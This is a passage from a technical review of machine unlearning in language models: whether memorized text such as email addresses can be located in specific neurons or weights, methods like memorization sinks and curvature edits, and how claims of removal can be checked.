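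The pattern was weaker for other details. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted resurfacing equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 but leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, so resistance to resurfacing doesn't always require precision.

### Whether the location matters

The two studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues looked at the balance between forgetting and retention, and found that changing a random region works as well as changing the right one. Boglioni and colleagues also looked at whether deleted text resurfaces, and targeting the right region may help prevent that. If unlearning leaves the original weights intact and trains other weights to suppress an address, a little further training might undo the suppression. Changing the weights that hold the address could prevent this.

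LACUNA does not establish that advantage, though. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their training objectives and in how many weights they can change, as well as in whether they are given the location. Any of these differences could explain OracleGrad's results. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a control that applies OracleGrad's objective to a random region of the same size. Lee and colleagues used this kind of control, so their comparison is the fairer test of location.

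The studies also confined data differently. Lee and colleagues used whole weight vectors in feed-forward blocks and trained on the forget set last. Boglioni and colleagues used scattered individual weights, including some in attention, and mixed the personal details with ordinary text. Either the choice of weights or the way the data was ordered in training could change how much the location matters.

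Guo and colleagues' experiments with facts about athletes provide some independent support for the idea that where a model is edited affects how permanent the change is, since old answers returned less often after edits to the lookup layers. Those edits replaced facts instead of deleting passages, so the evidence is indirect.

For now, the developer with the email address can't use OracleGrad, because it requires knowing where the text is stored, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. Hard Concrete is the obvious candidate for estimating the location, but neither study tried retraining the neurons it selects.

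### Preparing for deletion before training

A developer could avoid the search by deciding where memorized text will go before the model sees it. The simplest way is to mask gradients so that a piece of text changes only the weights set aside for it. Boglioni and colleagues trained LACUNA's models with a form of this masking, and the models' general benchmark scores barely changed. But they did not try deleting the set-aside weights, which had also been trained on ordinary text.

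In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter separation, dividing the neurons in each feed-forward block into one group that learned only from repeated stories and another that learned only from the rest. The model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and this damage grew as training went on.

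The second problem is more surprising, since the memorization neurons had never learned from the other stories. But they were still active while the model processed those stories, so the general neurons learned to depend on the output of neurons that the developer meant to remove.

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative lets the general neurons learn from everything. The remaining neurons form a pool of "sinks", and each passage activates only a fixed subset of them, chosen by an identifier. The general neurons tend to forget a passage's exact wording between repetitions because other text keeps changing them. The passage's sinks are active less often, so they retain the wording better. Once the sinks can reproduce the passage, little error remains to train the general neurons to memorize it. The general neurons also learn not to depend on any particular sink, because most sinks are off at any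 moment.

After training, the developer switches off all the sinks. In the small story model, this raised the error on repeated stories from near zero to roughly two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them, and the model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones, so a good deal of memorization can remain. The method also depends on recognizing repeated passages during training, although it tolerated inconsistent identifiers in up to 10% of cases.

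A developer who wants to delete one source and keep the others can't do so by switching off every sink, because that removes memorized text in general. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the design to delete individual sources. They trained a 1B model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source. Each feed-forward block had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Two articles would share about one sink per block on average (100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25), so the model can separate millions of articles without adding neurons for each one.

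To unlearn an article, the researchers used the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of plausible wrong ones. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article, but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere and some that a model retrained without the article could still infer. By contrast, NPO and a simpler gradient method damaged the model's knowledge of related articles about as fast as they removed the target.

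A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted their text and answered questions about them as well as a model that had never seen them. The removal also withstood a search for prompts that would extract the text, as well as further training on part of the books. The same kind of training reversed NPO within ten steps. On four general benchmarks, the design scored about the same as an ordinary transformer of equal size.

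This is the closest any of these methods comes to the ideal of retraining without the data, although the models are small by current standards. The experiments also only switched off the source's sinks without erasing them, so someone with the model's weights could switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest permanently setting the source's sinks to zero, which would also take a few neurons away from many other articles.

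The developer must also choose the sources before training. If each web page is a source, switching off one page removes an email address that appears only there. But the design is meant to keep facts that several sources share, so an address that appears on twenty pages would probably stay in the model until the developer had found and switched off all twenty.

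## Checking a claim that data has been located or removed

A developer who has deleted an email address from a model may have to convince others that it is gone, such as the person who requested the deletion, a regulator or a court. A researcher may publish a list of neurons and claim that they store a certain passage. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the other, because the first is about whether the model still contains something and the second is about where the model stores it.

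### Whether the model contains the passage

In a recent German case, the presence of memorized text in a model was itself an issue. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025, the court largely agreed. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both the memorized lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions under copyright law. The ruling was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de.

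GEMA's argument works equally well whether the lyrics depend on fifty neurons or half a million. If a model outputs a long and distinctive text, it must contain that text in some form.

It is less clear whether a model has memorized a shorter or more predictable passage. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that Pythia models can guess a significant share of the training text that they reproduce exactly, because the opening largely determines what follows. For example, a model can continue a numbered list or a piece of standard code without having memorized it.

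Showing that a passage is absent is harder. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, gave a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, the first 50 tokens of paragraphs it had memorized. In one case, replacing the word "email" in the opening with a random token shortened the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5. Someone who tested only the altered opening would have concluded that the model had not memorized the paragraph.

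Exact matching can also fail for trivial reasons. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences earlier researchers had listed as memorized by the same models. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups. Anyone checking a deletion should therefore try several openings and count near matches.

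### Which parts of the model the search covered

Chang and colleagues ranked only feed-forward neurons. If attention layers store part of a passage, a list like theirs is incomplete however accurate it is, and deleting every neuron on it may leave some of the passage in the model.

Stoehr and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-Neo's error on a paragraph responds to small changes in each weight, and compared memorized paragraphs with others. Memorization seemed to involve many layers and components, with relatively large responses in the lower layers for memorized text. One attention head near the bottom of the model stood out. It attends mostly to rare words in the paragraph's opening, and changing those words often disrupts the recitation.

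Stoehr and colleagues then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients to make the model forget the memorized paragraphs. This worked better than training every weight and did less damage to other text, while training a random 0.1% failed. The result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that random regions work about as well as located ones, but it is weaker evidence of location than it looks. Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights using the same objective that they then trained on. Small steps in these weights have the largest effect on that objective, so training them should work well in a run of only ten steps, wherever the text is. Lee and colleagues also trained 10% of the vectors they searched, which gives a random selection much more room to succeed.

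Separate evidence indicates that gradients are an unreliable guide to where a model memorizes data. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, made 12-layer models memorize wrong labels in two chosen layers, then tested whether four methods could identify those layers. The layer that gradients ranked highest was one of the two just over 60% of the time, compared with the one time in six expected from guessing. On a Pythia model, gradients did barely better than guessing.

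When Dankers and Titov let the models memorize wrong labels in any layer, replacing a single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In two tasks they examined closely, undoing all of it required replacing seven to ten layers. The layers that mattered most varied by task. These results may not carry over to recited paragraphs, which are very different from wrong labels for film reviews, but they are a reason to be suspicious of a claim that data has been located in one layer.

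Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to tell from the attention patterns of three Pythia models whether a model was guessing a passage, recalling it or processing text it had not memorized. The most informative patterns were in the lower layers for guessed passages. For recalled passages, they were near the top, where the model relied on the few tokens just before the one it was predicting. Dentan and colleagues suggest that Stoehr and colleagues' results pointed to the lower layers because 54% of the dataset in that earlier study was code, which is often easy to guess.

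Eichin and colleagues' results make that explanation less convincing. They removed code and repetitive passages from their Pythia data and still found that the lower layers, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, were the most involved in memorization. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, removed memorized text from the final model. Both studies could be right, though, because they measured different things. Eichin and colleagues traced where training had changed the model's predictions. Dentan and colleagues looked for attention patterns that distinguish kinds of text, but didn't switch anything off to test whether the model depended on it.

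Because of this disagreement, a search of feed-forward neurons can't show that a passage is stored only there, though it can still show which of those neurons matter most to the passage.

### How many of the listed neurons are correct

As the INJ results showed, a search can find most of the right neurons and still list mostly wrong ones. How many are wrong depends on the length of the list:

share of the list that is correct = recall × (number of correct neurons / number listed)

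When 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B are correct and Hard Concrete lists 0.5%, this gives 0.823 × 0.1 / 0.5, or about 16%. Shorter lists contain fewer errors but miss more:

| Share of neurons listed | Neurons listed | Correct neurons on the list | Correct neurons missed | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 524 | 243 | 281 | 46% |
| 0.2% | 1,049 | 348 | 176 | 33% |
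| 0.5% | 2,621 | 431 | 93 | 16% |

The counts are calculated from Chang and colleagues' average recall and the model's 524,288 neurons. Even a perfect method could not get above 20% on the longest list, because only 524 of its 2,621 neurons can be correct. Hard Concrete's 16% is close to that limit and about 160 times better than chance. Still, it would be wrong to say that the listed neurons store the sentence, because about 2,190 of them were not trained on it.

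When a model has memorized a passage in ordinary training, nobody knows how long the list of locations storing it should be. Someone who publishes such a list could also plant a few sentences in known locations in the same model, run the same search with the same list length, and report what share of the planted locations it found and what share of the locations it listed were correct.

### What happened to similar passages

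An average over many unrelated passages can hide the kind of damage that Chang and colleagues found among mailing addresses. In GPT2-XL, removing a passage with Hard Concrete at 0.5% cut accuracy on the 99 other test passages by an average of 4.8 points. The average would be the same if, hypothetically, six closely related passages lost 79 points each and the other 93 lost nothing. A small category could therefore lose most of its accuracy even when the average side effects look mild.

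A claim that one address has been located or removed needs other addresses as controls, ideally ones with similar names or from the same company, with their results reported separately. If the model forgets these too, the located neurons may help recall addresses in general. Unrelated poems and random web text are still useful for detecting broader damage.

### Whether there is an independent reference

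Suppose a researcher uses Integrated Gradients to decide which neurons hold a passage, then reports that a new method finds 80% of them. That number only measures how much the two methods agree. If Integrated Gradients misses neurons that can substitute for each other, a new method that misses them too will score well, and a better one may score badly.

Boglioni and colleagues argue in the LACUNA paper that a location from one attribution method can't show whether that method or any other is correct, because "no independent reference exists". They add, citing Chang and colleagues, that memorized sequences largely share the neurons such methods identify, which would make these neurons too diffuse a target. The argument about circularity doesn't depend on this second claim, which goes further than Chang and colleagues' original results, where dropout usually hurt the target passage several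 times more than other passages.

Planting data, as INJ and LACUNA do, avoids the circularity because the experimenter chooses the location before the search. But it can favour methods that resemble the planting procedure. In Dankers and Titov's test, the two methods that replace or retrain whole layers found the planted layers almost perfectly. The researchers warn that this is partly because they planted the labels by freezing whole layers. INJ may similarly overstate how well its methods work, because it plants sentences in the same units that the methods rank. Tests with planted data also can't confirm where a passage is stored if the model learned it without planting.

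For naturally memorized text, the best available check is to drop out the located neurons, as the DEL benchmark does. The result depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a second attribution method, so the check isn't circular.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, combine this kind of check with a way of reading weights. They translate a feed-forward weight vector into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary, showing which words the vector makes more likely. If the highest-scoring words all concern one subject, the vector probably encodes something about it. They used this method to build ConceptVectors, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts and their vectors in two open models. They found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Directly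 ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

The first finding would be circular on its own, since the vectors count as the location only because of how the researchers interpreted them. An unlearning method might leave them unchanged and still remove the knowledge from somewhere else. The ablation largely answers this objection. If damaging a vector removes the knowledge, the vector contributes to it, so finding the vector intact after unlearning is good evidence that some of the knowledge remains.

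ConceptVectors is much better at exposing a false claim of removal than at confirming a true one. Ablating a vector doesn't show that it is the only place involved in storing the knowledge, so a large change to it would not prove that the knowledge was gone. The test also measures knowledge of concepts, and a model could lose much of what it knows about a subject and still recite a particular sentence.

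### How specific the claim is

Some methods look for what memorized passages have in common rather than for a single passage. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For one memorized passage, curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change stops the model from reciting it. Different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks almost flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text stay curved.

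To find the flat directions, the researchers run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the inputs to a weight matrix W and the gradients at its output. They calculate a set of input directions qⱼ and output directions pᵢ from these records, and rewrite the matrix as

W = Σ cᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼᵀ

Each term gets an estimated curvature aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ is the average squared size of the gradients along pᵢ and bⱼ is the average squared size of the inputs along qⱼ. The researchers keep the highest-curvature terms that together account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They do this in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

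They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual feed-forward weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a forget set and well on other text. They also tried a simpler edit that drops a matrix's smallest singular components without measuring curvature. The historical quotations in the table are memorized passages that were not in BalancedSubnet's forget set.

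| Method (7B model) | Forget set still recited exactly (%) | Historical quotations still recited exactly (%) | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The curvature edit is much better than BalancedSubnet at suppressing memorized text in general. Its advantage over the simpler edit is small here but larger in the 1B model. In that model, however, its perplexity was higher than BalancedSubnet's (26.53 against 25.41), so its lower perplexity in the table is not a consistent advantage. The curvature edit needs no list of passages to forget, but the researchers used some known memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

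If the goal is to delete only the forget set, the quotations in the same table should have survived. After BalancedSubnet was applied, the model could no longer recite about 40% of them exactly. Some of these changes were minor, since 79% of the quotations were still at least a close match, but the loss is hard to reconcile with a claim of precise removal.

The curvature edit also weakens abilities other than recitation. The edited 7B model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It kept 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact, with a drop of 78% relative to the original on questions about companies' chief executives.

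Merullo and colleagues think that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions, whether or not the model memorized those particular sums and facts. Their results support the claim that memorized passages, as a group, depend heavily on low-curvature directions in the layers they edited. The results don't show where any one passage is stored, and each of these directions can involve many neurons.

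Claims about single neurons can mislead in the opposite way. A neuron might have one function, such as helping the model produce addresses, and still contribute to hundreds of different addresses. This is an inference, though it would fit the confusion between addresses that Chang and colleagues found. Showing that a neuron responds only to addresses would therefore not show that it is specific to one customer's address. To find out, someone would have to switch it off and check which other addresses the model gets wrong.
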